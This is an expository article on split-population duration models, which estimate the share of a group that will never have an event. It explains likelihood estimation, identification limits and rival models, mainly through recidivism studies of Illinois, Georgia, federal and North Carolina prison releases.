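# Split-population duration models: estimating how many will never reoffend, never buy or never fail

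## How a model with a never-occurring share works

A split-population duration model is a statistical model of waiting times for a group in which some members will eventually have a particular event and the rest never will. Criminologists use such models for people released from prison who may reoffend, market researchers for households that may try a new product, and engineers for components that may fail. In each field, the records stop on some date, when many members of the group have not had the event. The model estimates how many of them never will. Nobody can observe that number directly, but a state needs it to plan prison places, and a company needs it to decide whether to launch a drink nationally. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, face a harder version of this problem, because AGI will arrive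 once or not at all and there is no group to count.

### Follow-up, censoring and the plateau

Follow-up is how long a researcher observes the units. It tends to be short in research on recidivism (the return to crime or, in much of this literature, to prison). *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1987) analysed North Carolina prison releases with a follow-up of 70 to 81 months, at a time when most studies ran for three years or less.

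A unit that has not had the event when follow-up ends is censored. The analyst knows only that its waiting time is longer than the follow-up. A man who returns to prison a month after follow-up ends and a man who never returns have the same entry in the data.

The hazard rate is the chance of the event in the next short interval for a unit that has not yet had it. If 600 people are still out of prison at the start of a month and 12 go back during it, the hazard rate that month is 2%, regardless of the original cohort's size.

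A plateau is a stretch in which the cumulative share with the event stops rising, or seems to. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) shows one in the records of 121 women with breast cancer that Boag analysed in 1949. The share who had died of the disease climbs for about 90 months after diagnosis and then hardly moves. One more death comes at 120.6 months, and the curve ends at 70%. The other 30% is an uncertain estimate of the share cured. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 48%, and Maller and colleagues regard even that interval as approximate.

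Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier estimator to draw such a curve despite the censoring. At each death, the estimator multiplies the share still alive by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of patients under observation just before. When a patient drops out of observation, n falls but the curve does not change. Near the right-hand end n is small, so the height at which the curve levels off can depend on a handful of people. A curve may also end above 0% by chance in a group where everyone is susceptible, so Maller and colleagues treat a plateau as only suggestive evidence of cured patients.

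### The model and its likelihood

The eventual share, p, is the proportion of units that will have the event if someone watches them for ever. The timing distribution, G(t), applies only to those units: it is the proportion of them that have had the event by time t. A unit has had the event by time t only if it is one of those that will have it and its wait has already ended. For the whole group, then, the cumulative share with the event is

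F(t) = p · G(t).

As t grows, G(t) rises towards 1 and F(t) rises towards p, so the never-occurring share is 1 − p. If p = 1, the formula becomes an ordinary duration model, in which every released prisoner eventually goes back.

To estimate p and G, an analyst writes down the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under given values of the unknowns, and searches for the values that make it largest. Each unit supplies one factor. Consider a unit that had the event at time t. It must be of the kind that will have the event, which has probability p, and its wait must end at t, for which the density is g(t), the rate at which G is rising at that moment. Its factor is

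p · g(t).

A censored unit, watched until time t without the event, may be one that will never have it. That has probability 1 − p. Or it may be one that will have the event and has not had it yet, with probability p · (1 − G(t)). Nothing in the records separates these cases, so the factor adds them:

1 − p + p · (1 − G(t)).

Schmidt and Witte write the likelihood in this form. They also let p and the timing depend separately on a person's characteristics, because something that makes a return to prison more likely does not necessarily make it happen sooner.

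How much of the answer comes from the data? Suppose every unit has the same follow-up, T, and k units out of n have had the event. For any given G, a little calculus shows that the likelihood is largest at

p = (k/n) / G(T),

or at p = 1 if that ratio is more than 1. The share k/n is a plain count. G(T) is the proportion of all the eventual events that have already come by the end of follow-up, and the analyst has to infer it from the shape of the curve so far. Say that 35% of a cohort has gone back to prison after a year. If the fitted timing distribution puts G(T) at 0.7, the estimate of p is 50%. If a different one puts it at 0.4, the estimate is 87.5%.

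Estimates of p, the share that will eventually have the event, are weakest early on. If the units that will have the event share a constant hazard rate λ, then G(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small, G(t) is close to λt and F(t) is close to pλt, so early counts determine the product of p and λ but give very little information about either one separately. For example, a cohort in which half the members have a hazard of 0.1 a month and the rest never have the event produces 48 events per thousand members in the first month, compared with 49 if every member has a hazard of 0.05. The totals differ clearly only once the curves bend, and by month 12 they are 349 and 451.

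Maller and colleagues call follow-up sufficient when it can last at least as long as the longest possible wait among the units that will have the event. Otherwise, the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve tends to fall below p, which makes the never-occurring share look too large, and a bigger sample does not remove the error. Several distributions that analysts commonly choose for G, including the exponential, have no longest wait, so no follow-up is strictly sufficient for them. Analysts settle for follow-up long enough that only a negligible proportion of the events would come later, but that proportion depends on the part of G that lies beyond the data.

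### Why the hazard rate falls

In an invented cohort of 1,000 released prisoners, p is 0.5 and the 500 who will go back to prison have a constant hazard of 0.1 a month. The cohort's hazard starts at 0.05, because half its members will never go back. By month 12, 349 people have gone back. Of the 651 still out, 500 never will go back and 151 will, so the hazard for the remaining group has fallen to 0.1 × 151/651, or about 0.023. By month 24, the number who have gone back is 455. Only 45 of the remaining 545 will ever return, and the hazard is about 0.008, a sixth of its starting value.

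Nobody in this cohort has reformed. Each person's own hazard has stayed at 0.1 or at zero throughout, and the group's hazard has fallen because the people with a hazard above zero keep leaving it. The general formula is

h(t) = p · g(t) / (1 − p · G(t)),

with the new events on top and the units still waiting underneath. Schmidt and Witte name this as the reason why split-population models tend to imply very rapidly falling hazard rates. The same arithmetic gives odds for an individual. In the invented cohort, someone still out at month 12 has a 77% chance of being a person who will never go back, and someone still out at month 24 has a 92% chance.

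A falling hazard does not prove that there is a never-occurring share. A cohort's hazard also falls if every member's own hazard declines, as it may when people age, find work or stop drinking. The sorting effect can occur even when no unit has a hazard of exactly zero, as long as hazards differ between units.

### A rival with no never-occurring share

The exponential-gamma model has just that feature. Every unit has its own constant hazard λ, always above zero, and the hazards vary across units by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Its shape parameter is r. A further parameter, α, sets the scale, so that the average hazard is r/α. A unit with hazard λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of still waiting at time t. The average of that chance over the gamma distribution is (α/(α + t))^r, and the cumulative share with the event is therefore

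F(t) = 1 − (α/(α + t))^r.

Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2019) write out the integral in *Exploring the Equivalence of Two Common Mixture Models for Duration Data*. As t grows without limit, F(t) approaches 1, so every unit eventually has the event. The group's hazard still falls over time because units with high hazards tend to have the event first. The hazards of the units still waiting at time t again follow a gamma distribution, with α + t in place of α, so the group's hazard is r/(α + t).

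Another invented cohort of 1,000 has r = 0.32 and α = 4.25, with time in months. Because the shape parameter r is so far below 1, many units have hazards close to zero and a few have high ones. The table compares the expected counts with those of the invented prison cohort, which has p = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.1.

| Month | Events, split-population model | Events, exponential-gamma model |
|---|---|---|
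| 3 | 130 | 157 |
| 6 | 226 | 246 |
| 12 | 349 | 349 |
| 24 | 455 | 455 |
| 36 | 486 | 513 |
| 60 | 499 | 581 |
| 120 | 500 | 660 |
| 240 | 500 | 726 |
| Never | 500 | 0 |

An analyst who has only the counts from the end of years one and two cannot choose between these models, although the split-population model puts the never-occurring share at 50% and the exponential-gamma model puts it at zero. A third year of data would help a good deal, because the split-population model predicts 32 more events that year and the exponential-gamma model predicts 58. After ten years, their predictions differ by 160 people.

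At month 3 the models differ by 27 events, which is more than chance would usually produce in a cohort of this size, so monthly counts could provide evidence against a constant hazard. They would not determine the never-occurring share, because data up to month 24 constrain only the product p · G(t) over that period. For any p from 0.455 to 1, G(t) can equal the exponential-gamma curve divided by p for the first two years and reach 1 at some later date. The resulting split-population model fits the first two years exactly as well as the exponential-gamma model does. The counts alone therefore establish only that p is at least 0.455, and a narrower estimate requires an assumption about the shape of G.

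"Zero" in the bottom row of the table also needs some care. With these parameters, the exponential-gamma model predicts that half the cohort will be back in prison by about month 33, but that it will take some 470 years to reach 90%. Nearly a fifth of the cohort have a hazard below 0.001 a month, which means an average wait of more than 80 years. For people, that amounts to never. The difference between the models that matters is over the next five or ten years, when one curve is flat and the other is still climbing, and a longer follow-up can show which is right.

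The mixed exponential model is an intermediate case, in which the population consists of groups that each have their own constant hazard. In *Recent Advances in the Statistics of Recidivism Measurement*, Harris, Kaylan and Maltz (1981) developed it for evaluating correctional programmes. If there are two groups and one has a hazard of zero, the model becomes the split-population model. In *The value of simple models in new product forecasting and customer-base analysis*, Fader and Hardie (2005) rate the constant-hazard split model almost as good as the exponential-gamma model at forecasting first purchases.

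### Early uses and names

According to Maller and colleagues, Boag seems to have been the first to see the need for such a model and to fit one. He had collected records from cancer centres in England and found that the survival times of patients who died of the disease followed a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve) quite well. He reasoned that if a sample consisted mainly of patients treated early, an analysis ten years later would find a similar spread of deaths, along with a large group still alive and free of symptoms. From this, one should conclude that "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment". For the 121 women with breast cancer, an exponential timing distribution fitted slightly better than the lognormal. Boag kept the lognormal because it also described the other cancers in his collection, so he chose G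 partly on evidence from outside the sample.

Schmidt and Witte begin the statistical history later, with a 1961 paper by Anscombe. Fader and colleagues cite the same paper as an early use of the exponential-gamma model, for first purchases of new products, so it belongs to the history of both rival models. Lomax had already applied the exponential-gamma formula to business failures in 1954, and it is often called the Lomax distribution or the Pareto distribution of the second kind. Later researchers fitted it to the lengths of jobs, strikes and wars.

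The split-population model has several names. Criminologists and economists use "split population". Medical statisticians call it a cure model, or mixture cure model, and describe units that will never have the event as cured, immune or long-term survivors. Fader and Hardie call it the "exponential with never triers", a continuous-time relative of an older grocery-sales model by Fourt and Woodlock. Reliability engineers refer to a limited failure population. Mathematicians call F(t) an improper or "defective" distribution, because it levels off at p instead of reaching 1. Maltz and McCleary introduced the model to criminology in 1977 to describe parolees. Stein and Lloyd (1981), in *The Maltz-McCleary Model of Recidivism*, reformulated it without a defective distribution so that they could work out how uncertain its estimates were.

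## The 1977 parole model and the dispute over it

Stollmack and Harris began in 1974 to treat released prisoners the way engineers treat machine parts. In their model everyone has the same constant hazard rate, a, and the share who have failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−at).

Depending on the study, "failing" means a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison. Stollmack and Harris applied the model to a halfway house in Washington, D.C. The proportions who had failed did not differ significantly between the residents and a control group, but the hazard rates did. Because the model's curve rises to 1, it implies that everyone eventually fails and that a programme can at most delay failure.

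Maltz and McCleary (1977), in *The Mathematics of Behavioral Change*, put the eventual share p in front of the curve:

F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−at)).

They thought the older calculation threatened construct validity, meaning that its result might not measure what evaluators thought it did. Their version estimates both the fraction of participants who will remain successful and how quickly the others fail. They illustrated it with a cohort Taylor had described in 1971, in which 108 of 257 Illinois parolees failed during a 22-month follow-up.

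The added parameter greatly changes the long-run forecast. Without it, the best-fitting hazard rate for this cohort is about 0.029 a month, which implies that 97% will fail within ten years. With it, the estimate of p is 0.42, and the model predicts about one more failure after month 22.

### Estimates that moved with the follow-up

In 1978 a reanalysis in the journal *Evaluation Quarterly* found that the estimates shifted systematically as more months of data went into them. The Illinois counts show this drift. The table uses the monthly version of the model, in which a person who will eventually fail has a probability q of getting through any given month without failing. When everyone has the same follow-up, fitting the model takes only four numbers: the cohort size, the length of follow-up, the number of failures and the sum of the times to failure.

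| Months of data used | Failures so far | Estimate of p | Forecast of failures by month 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 6 | 81 | 0.33 | 86 |
| 12 | 99 | 0.40 | 102 |
| 22 | 108 | 0.42 | (actual: 108) |

Another 47 failures occurred in the 19 months after month 3, although an analyst who stopped at month 3 would have concluded that 96% of all eventual failures had already happened.

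The cause lies in the first few weeks. Fitted to all 22 months, the model predicts 22 failures in month 1, 18 in month 2 and 14 in month 3, but the actual counts were 44, 9 and 8. The model assumes that everyone who will fail has the same constant hazard, which does not fit a burst of failures followed by a slow trickle. With data from only the early months, the sharp drop after the burst looks like the start of a plateau, so the fitted G(T) is close to 1 and the estimate of p is barely above the share who have already failed.

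In the model's favour, the estimate changed little between months 12 and 22, so the curve had flattened by then. But three people still failed in month 22, after four months without a failure.

Stollmack raised objections of his own in 1979, and the reformulation by Stein and Lloyd was partly a reply to them. Late in 1981 another article argued that neither the Stollmack–Harris model nor its successor fitted Taylor's data very well, and proposed adding a constant to the exponent:

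F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−(at + b))).

The new model reportedly fitted the same data rather well. At t = 0 its formula gives p · (1 − e^(−b)) rather than zero, as though some parolees had failed at the moment of release. This helps it fit a cohort in which 29 of the 108 failures came in the first half-month. The constant b describes this early burst but does not explain it, and it does not change the plateau.

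### Maltz's defence of the model

Maltz (1981), in *Developing Improved Techniques for Evaluating Correctional Programs*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice, argued that analysts should consider more than how closely a model fits the data. They should also ask whether it reflects the process that produces the data, whether its parameters mean something, and whether it forecasts well. He defended the 1977 model on these three grounds.

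He gave two reasons to include a share of people who never have a recorded failure. Some people do stop offending, and he cited three studies with follow-ups of six to eighteen years that suggested this. Others fail, but their failure is not recorded. They may be arrested in another state, plead guilty to a lesser charge that does not count, enter a diversion programme, or get immunity for testifying.

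The second part changes the meaning of 1 − p to the share of people who will never appear in a particular set of records. For one North Carolina cohort, Maltz estimated p at 0.87 when failure meant rearrest and 0.81 when it meant reconviction, so the estimated share who would never fail was 13% or 19%, depending on the definition.

Maltz then explained why those who do fail should have a constant hazard. A person may commit crimes in any pattern over time, but only a few lead to an arrest; he put the share between 5% and 20%. The arrests are therefore a thinned-out version of the crimes. Probability theory has a result for such cases. If the thinning does not depend on the original pattern and removes most of the events, the remaining events arrive almost at random, whatever the original pattern was. The wait until the first arrest is then approximately exponential, so the hazard is roughly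 constant.

If someone commits one crime every month and has a 10% chance of arrest each time, the timing of the first arrest is random even though the crimes are regular. The hazard of a first arrest is 0.1 in every month, and the chance of having no arrest is 28% after one year and 2% after three.

The argument is a good one for an individual, but it does not show that everyone in a cohort has the same hazard. A person who commits ten crimes a month and a person who commits two a year will both have exponential waits for an arrest, but with very different averages, and the cohort's curve will be a mixture of the two. Such a mixture would produce the early burst in the Illinois data. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since police looking for a suspect may start with people who have just left prison.

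The two halves of the defence are also in some tension. If someone keeps offending, immunity or a diversion programme hides one event, but the next arrest is still to come. By the thinning argument, a missed record usually means a lower hazard and a later failure. It produces a true never-failing case only if the person also stops offending, dies or moves out of reach of the records.

### Rival accounts of a falling hazard

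Howard Bloom, writing in 1979, started from a different belief about people: the longer they avoid crime after release, the less likely they are to return to it. He wanted a hazard that starts above zero, always falls, falls more and more slowly, and approaches zero. His choice was

h(t) = b · e^(−ct).

Maltz replied that the split-population model also meets these conditions, as do infinitely many other functions, so Bloom's choice was reasonable but arbitrary. He also pointed out that Bloom himself saw no interpretation of b and c that would be useful to policy makers, whereas an official can immediately understand a range for p.

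Bloom's model also implies that some people never have the event, although it has no parameter for their share. The hazard declines so fast that the share of people who have had the event levels off at 1 − e^(−b/c). For the Illinois parolees, b is 0.101 and c is 0.178, which gives an eventual share of 0.43, compared with 0.42 in the split-population model. Unlike the split-population model, Bloom's assumes that everyone leaves prison with the same risk and that everyone's risk declines.

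Maltz then showed that even his own formula does not require two kinds of people. In what he called the "critical time" model, everyone starts with the same hazard, λ. Each person also has a constant chance per unit of time, μ, of reaching a turning point after which the hazard drops to zero. The cohort's curve is then identical to that of the split-population model, with

p = λ / (λ + μ)

and with λ + μ as the hazard rate in the timing distribution. For the Illinois cohort, λ would be 0.088 a month and μ would be 0.119. On this reading, the 58% who never fail are simply those who reached their turning point before they failed. No amount of data on first failures could separate this account from one in which two groups existed on the day of release. For an evaluator the difference is large, because a programme might speed up the turning point but could not change a fixed type.

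In 1980 Donald Morrison proposed modeling recidivism with the exponential-gamma model, in which everyone eventually fails. Maltz objected that the model makes no explicit allowance for people who do not fail, that the cohort's curve does not uniquely determine the distribution of hazards, and that there is little prior reason to choose a gamma distribution.

None of these arguments is decisive. Whether some people never fail is the question in dispute. The uniqueness objection is wrong in principle, because a curve known exactly would determine the distribution of hazards behind it, but it is fair in practice, because 22 monthly counts cannot determine it. The split-population model also assumes a distribution of hazards, with only two values, one of them zero. Maltz defended such simple mixtures as parsimonious.

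Morrison's model fits Taylor's data well. The table compares the number of failures among the 257 parolees with the numbers from two formulas, each with two parameters. The split-population figures use p = 0.42 and q = 0.79, and the exponential-gamma figures use r = 0.125 and α = 0.28.

| Month | Actual | Split-population model | Exponential-gamma model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 | 61 | 54 | 68 |
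| 6 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| 12 | 99 | 102 | 97 |
| 22 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 120 | not observed | 109 | 137 |

The exponential-gamma model fits the first month well, while the split-population model fits it badly. After that, the two fit about equally well. At ten years their predictions differ by 28 people, or 11% of the cohort. So the data used to introduce the never-occurring share to criminology can be fitted without one.

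The remaining rival model is the mixed exponential model of Harris and colleagues, who gave the successful group a small hazard because they thought a hazard of exactly zero might be incorrect. Maltz described this smaller hazard as an "ambient" rate, the rate at which people in the general population get into trouble. The change improves the fit to the Illinois counts a good deal, lowering the chi-square statistic (the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count) from 46.5 to 17.7.

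The three-parameter model is useful only when one of its two hazards is much smaller than the other. If they are of similar size, the mixture is hard to distinguish from a single exponential curve with a hazard in between.

A low chi-square can also be misleading. On the Illinois data, the Weibull distribution, whose hazard rises or falls as a power of time, has the lowest value, 13.5. It fits the early burst of failures well but predicts 119 failures by month 22, when the actual number was 108 and the gap was widening. Maltz concluded that the model that best fits the known data may not be the best one for forecasting.

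### Estimates that land on p = 1

Maltz simulated cohorts with parameters he had chosen to see how far chance alone could move the estimates. He used 100 or 1,000 people, a follow-up of 12 or 24 months, and a true p of 1.0 or 0.75. In every case q was 0.95, so 5% of the remaining eventual failures came each month. For each of the eight combinations he drew many cohorts, usually 100, and plotted the pair of estimates from each.

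Under some conditions, a number of the estimates of p were exactly 1. Because p cannot exceed 1, this happens when chance variation in the timing of failures makes the fitted G(T) smaller than the share who have already failed.

When follow-up is short, a small chance variation can push the estimate of p to 1. With a true p of 0.75 and a follow-up of 12 months, 100 people produce on average 19.9 failures in the first half-year and 14.6 in the second. A model with p = 1 and a lower monthly risk, 3.5%, expects 19.1 and 15.4. The two differ by less than one person in each half-year, so if a single failure comes a few months late, the best estimate can become p = 1. With 1,000 people the difference is about eight, which can still easily arise by chance.

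Lengthening the follow-up helps more than adding people, and doing both helps most. Over 24 months, the split per 100 people is 34.5 failures in the first year and 18.6 in the second, against 31.5 and 21.6 for the best model with p = 1. The difference is three people in a cohort of 100 and thirty in a cohort of 1,000. If the true value of p is 1, however, even a very large cohort will give an estimate of exactly 1 only about half the time. Otherwise, the estimate will fall below 1 by chance, wrongly implying that some people will never fail.

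The boundary also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable, because they assume that estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve. Maltz found the scatter extremely far from a bell curve in many cases, even with large cohorts. But the contours of the likelihood often matched the scatter well, so he used the likelihood to draw confidence regions, though he called this basis "admittedly limited". He also used Bayesian estimates, which average over all possible values of p and q, weighting each pair by its likelihood.

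He needed them for a sample of 1,902 people released from prison in Georgia in the early 1970s. Of these, 479 (25%) had a recorded rearrest, yet the maximum-likelihood estimate of p was 1. The estimate was also 1 for most of the subgroups. When Maltz divided the sample into ten age bands, it was exactly 1 for five of them and 0.38 for the oldest. The Bayesian estimate for the whole sample was 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

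That is more believable than 1, but an average over possible values of p can never equal 1. When the data contain little information, the average also depends heavily on the starting assumption that all values are equally likely. Maltz treated a large gap between the two estimates as a warning that the likelihood had an awkward shape and that the intervals around the estimate were less meaningful.

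### Forecasts of months held back

For his holdout tests, Maltz fitted a model to the first few months of a data set, forecast the total number of failures at the end, and repeated this with more and more months. If M people have not failed by month T, the chance that any one of them fails by a later month t is

u = p · q^T · (1 − q^(t−T)) / (1 − p + p · q^T),

and the forecast is the number of failures so far plus M · u. The denominator is the chance of reaching month T without failing, and it includes everyone who never will.

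He compared the split-population model with Bloom's. On the Illinois data the two forecasts were within one standard deviation of each other from month 2 to month 21, so he saw no reason to prefer either. However, agreement between the two is a weak test. The split-population forecast from six months of data was 86 failures, and the actual number was 108 (see the earlier table). The forecast formula gives a standard deviation of about 2. Maltz acknowledged that this figure is too small when p and q are themselves estimates, and here it is far too small.

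On North Carolina data with a target of 47 months, the split-population model gave clearly better forecasts over a wider range of cut-off points. It was also generally better for four cohorts of federal parolees, which the US Parole Commission had sorted by risk and followed for 72 months.

The federal data also allowed a stricter test, because the Commission's research unit released the first 18 months in six-month instalments and the full six years only after the forecasts were complete. For the three better-risk cohorts, the forecasts came within one standard deviation of the actual totals at 72 months, which were 94 failures among 319 people, 255 among 483 and 336 among 472. For the cohort with the worst risk scores, the forecasts from 12 and 18 months of data fell well below the actual number.

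These tests don't show whether some parolees never fail, because Bloom's model also includes such a group and Maltz did not include Morrison's model in the comparison. In the poor-risk cohort, failures continued after the fitted curve had gone flat, as Morrison's model would predict. A second group with a small hazard would also allow for these late failures.

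## North Carolina prison releases, 1977–78

Maltz and McCleary's Illinois example covered 257 parolees for 22 months. Ten years later, Schmidt and Witte fitted split-population models to a cohort more than thirty times as large, followed for about six years. They also tested every model on people whose records they had not used to fit it.

### The cohort

The cohort was the 9,457 people who left a North Carolina prison between 1 July 1977 and 30 June 1978. In April 1984 Schmidt and Witte searched the state's correction records for returns to prison. Follow-up therefore ran 70 to 81 months, depending on release date.

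Schmidt and Witte discarded 130 records as defective, nearly always because the person had not left prison during that year. They dropped another 4,709 that lacked at least one of the personal characteristics needed for the study, including 4,287 with no entry on alcohol or drug abuse. They could have kept more people by leaving out that characteristic, but it was too good a predictor of return to prison. This left 4,618 people, slightly less than half the cohort. They acknowledged that the choice might bias the results. For example, if prison staff recorded drug histories mainly for certain kinds of inmate, the remaining sample would contain too many of those inmates.

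They then randomly chose 1,540 of the 4,618 people to fit the models, enough for precise results but few enough for their computer budget, and kept the other 3,078 for validation. By the end of follow-up, 36.6% of the fitting sample had returned to prison.

The hazard rate in this cohort rose at first and then fell very quickly. The rise may only reflect the time that arrest, trial and sentencing take after a new crime, but the data didn't include the offence dates needed to check this.

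### Five timing distributions, with and without a split

Schmidt and Witte tried five timing distributions. The exponential has a constant hazard, and the Weibull's hazard can only rise or only fall. The lognormal and the loglogistic allow a hazard that both rises and falls. The fifth, the LaGuerre distribution, multiplies an exponential curve by a polynomial, so it can take many shapes.

They fitted each distribution twice, first assuming that everyone eventually returns to prison and then allowing the share who eventually return, p, to be less than 1. Each error in the table is the largest gap in any month between the predicted and actual cumulative share of the validation sample that had returned to prison.

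| Timing distribution | Largest error, no split | Largest error, with split | Implied 25-year return rate, no split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.94 |
| Weibull | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.89 |
| Lognormal | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| Loglogistic | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.78 |
| LaGuerre | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.52 |

For the lognormal, the split reduced the largest error in the validation sample from about 114 people to about 15. Without a split, all five models predicted too many returns in the first few months and too few between the first and third years. All except the LaGuerre also predicted too many towards the end of follow-up. The split did not reduce the LaGuerre's largest error, because that model was already flexible enough to flatten out without it.

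The split lognormal model estimated that 45% of those released would ever return to prison (p = 0.45). By April 1984, 36.6% had returned, which would be about 81% of all eventual returns, so about 8 more people in every 100 would ever go back. The lognormal without a split implied that 41 more in every 100 would return by the twenty-fifth year, and the exponential implied 57 more.

The validation sample is good evidence that the split lognormal describes six years of returns in this cohort, but it is no evidence about the seventh year, because Schmidt and Witte observed it for exactly as long as the fitting sample. The 25-year rates in the last column are extrapolations, since neither group was followed that long. The high rates come mostly from models that already predicted too many late returns, which is a reason to doubt them. But the unsplit LaGuerre did not have that fault, and its 25-year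 rate is still 7 points above the highest rate the split lognormal can reach. Schmidt and Witte defended a long-run rate of about 0.5 by citing a few studies of other groups with very long follow-up.

The error of 0.005 is also partly due to luck. In *Improving Predictions of Offender Recidivism and Patterns of Offender Crime*, a set of reports from 1989 and 1990, Chung, Schmidt and Witte report a largest error of 0.012 when the fitting sample's own return curve is used as the forecast for the validation sample. Two random halves of one cohort differ by about that much, so no model can count on doing better.

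A harder test of the model is to predict returns to prison in a different group of people. Schmidt and Witte (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models*, added a second cohort, released between July 1979 and June 1980. Its follow-up ended on the same date as the first cohort's, so it lasted only 46 to 57 months. When Chung and colleagues used the split lognormal model from the first cohort to predict the second, the largest error was 0.053, ten times the error within the first cohort, because the later group returned to prison more often. A model that included personal characteristics cut the error to about 0.03, almost as good as a model fitted to the second cohort itself, so most of the difference between the cohorts came from the kinds of people released.

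### Whether a person returns, and when

In the fullest version of the model, characteristics enter in two places. Each person i has a score s, a weighted sum of characteristics such as age and number of earlier imprisonments, and the chance that the person will ever return is

p = 1 / (1 + e^s).

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance and a score of 1 gives 27%. For those who will return, the waiting time is lognormal, and the mean of its logarithm is a second weighted sum of the same characteristics, with its own weights. A characteristic can therefore affect whether people return, when they return, or both.

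Schmidt and Witte started with fifteen characteristics and dropped six that made no significant difference: marriage, schooling, work release, rule violations in prison, supervision after release, and whether the crime was against a person. The table shows where the other nine had statistically significant effects, first with lognormal timing and then with exponential timing.

| Characteristic | Lognormal timing | Exponential timing |
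|---|---|---|
| Time served | whether and when | whether and when |
| Age | whether and when | whether |
| Earlier imprisonments | whether and when | whether |
| Alcohol problem | whether and when | whether |
| Race | whether | whether |
| Hard-drug use | whether | whether |
| Sex | whether | whether |
| Felony sentence | when | when |
| Property offence | when | when |

People who were younger, had served longer sentences, had been imprisoned more often before or had an alcohol problem were more likely to return to prison and returned sooner. Black releasees, men and users of hard drugs were also more likely to return, but those who returned did so no sooner than others. According to the lognormal estimates, being white lowers a 50% chance of eventual return to 34%. Among those who return, a felony sentence roughly doubles the typical time to return, and a property offence shortens it by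 about 43%.

An ordinary model with one set of weights could not have separated these effects. The distinction matters because a programme that only delays return looks successful in a one-year evaluation but makes no difference in the long run.

But the results for three of the nine characteristics changed with the choice of timing distribution. Schmidt and Witte acknowledged that analysts seldom have much reason to believe strongly in any one distribution. They recommended testing the candidates carefully, and in their own tests the lognormal fitted clearly better than the exponential.

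Whether a characteristic affected the chance of return or its timing also varied between cohorts. Chung and colleagues repeated the analysis with extra terms, such as an indicator for very young releasees and combinations of two characteristics. In the first cohort, a property offence again led to an earlier return without making a return more likely. In the second, it made a return more likely but had no significant effect on timing. In that cohort, race and sex mattered only among people with no earlier imprisonment.

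### What happened to p when people were allowed to differ

The estimate of 0.45 comes from a model that treats all releasees as alike. When Schmidt and Witte let the waiting time depend on the nine characteristics but kept a single p for everyone, the estimate rose to 0.71, with the same people, follow-up and lognormal distribution.

If waiting times differ between people, a middle-aged man with one short sentence may have a very long expected wait before returning to prison, so there is less need to assume a group that never returns. The exponential-gamma model is a rival to the split-population model for the same reason.

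Support for a single never-returning share also weakened as characteristics were added. Statisticians compare such models by log-likelihood, and a gain of about 2 from one added parameter is the threshold for statistical significance. Without characteristics, adding p, the share who eventually return, to the lognormal model raised the log-likelihood by 28 according to the values Schmidt and Witte list, or by about 50 according to their text. With nine characteristics in the timing part of the model, the gain was about 8. With the twelve terms that Chung and colleagues settled on, it was 2.5. For the second cohort, they could not fit the split lognormal with their enlarged set of characteristics because the estimate of p went to 1 in every version they tried.

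This does not rule out a group of people who never return. In the first cohort, models in which people's characteristics affected whether they returned fitted better than models in which characteristics affected only the timing, and the model with both effects fitted best. In the second cohort, the model with both effects also fitted noticeably better than one in which everyone returns.

However, two nearly opposite models fit the second cohort about equally well, with log-likelihoods that differ by 1.7. In the first, everyone eventually returns to prison and people differ only in how long they take. In the second, people differ only in whether they return, and the time to return follows the same distribution for everyone who does.

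### Deaths and returns in other states

Schmidt and Witte counted a return to prison only if it appeared in North Carolina's own records. Men who were imprisoned in another state, or who died before returning, therefore look the same in the data as men who stayed in North Carolina and had not returned to prison by April 1984. The model treats all three groups as censored and uses them as evidence for a plateau.

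Maltz's "critical time" model shows how death and departure from the state affect p, because the hazard is zero after either event. Suppose that everyone in a cohort would eventually return, with a hazard of 0.02 a month, but that 0.2% of those still out die or leave the state permanently each month. Recorded returns then level off at 0.02/0.022, or 91%. An analyst would estimate that 9% never return, although nobody had given up crime.

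A prison department forecasting how many cells it will need can properly count people who have died or moved away as people who will not come back, but this would be an error for someone judging whether prison reforms people.

Schmidt and Witte also warned that any characteristic linked to moving away or dying would have a spurious link to returning to prison. For example, older people die at higher rates, so deaths may explain part of the lower return rate that the model attributes to age. Earlier research by Witte had suggested that relatively few releasees would go to prison outside North Carolina, but that their death rate was considerably higher than the general population's. Schmidt and Witte had no dates of death, so they could not censor people when they died and instead counted them as still free for years afterwards.

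Better records reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bierens and Carvalho (2007), in *Semi-Nonparametric Competing Risks Analysis of Recidivism*, used a federal data set that linked state and FBI records for prisoners released in eleven states in 1983 who were still alive at follow-up. In nine of the states, 47% of first rearrests were for felonies. The data for North Carolina and Texas contained no felony rearrests, which Bierens and Carvalho considered inconceivable as a reflection of actual behaviour. They suggested that the sample might be flawed, that the two states had kept incomplete records, or that potential felons had left without a trace.

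### Predictions for individuals

In the 1980s some American criminologists proposed "selective incapacitation", a policy of identifying the offenders most likely to reoffend and keeping them in prison longer. Schmidt and Witte asked whether their models could identify these offenders.

They ranked the 3,078 people in the validation sample by predicted risk and selected the top 36.6%, the share that had returned to prison in the fitting sample.

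| Prediction | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will return | 595 | 532 | 1,127 |
| Will not return | 540 | 1,411 | 1,951 |

The false positive rate, the share of predicted returners who did not return, was 47%. The false negative rate, the share of predicted non-returners who returned, was 28%. Picking names at random would have given rates of about 63% and 37%. The results were also better than those of the earlier studies Schmidt and Witte compared them with, one of which had error rates of 62% and 64%.

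The split contributed nothing to this improvement, because the ranking came from a proportional hazards model. In that model, each characteristic multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, and there is no separate group who never return. The split models gave somewhat different probabilities but ranked people in nearly the same order, with about the same error rates.

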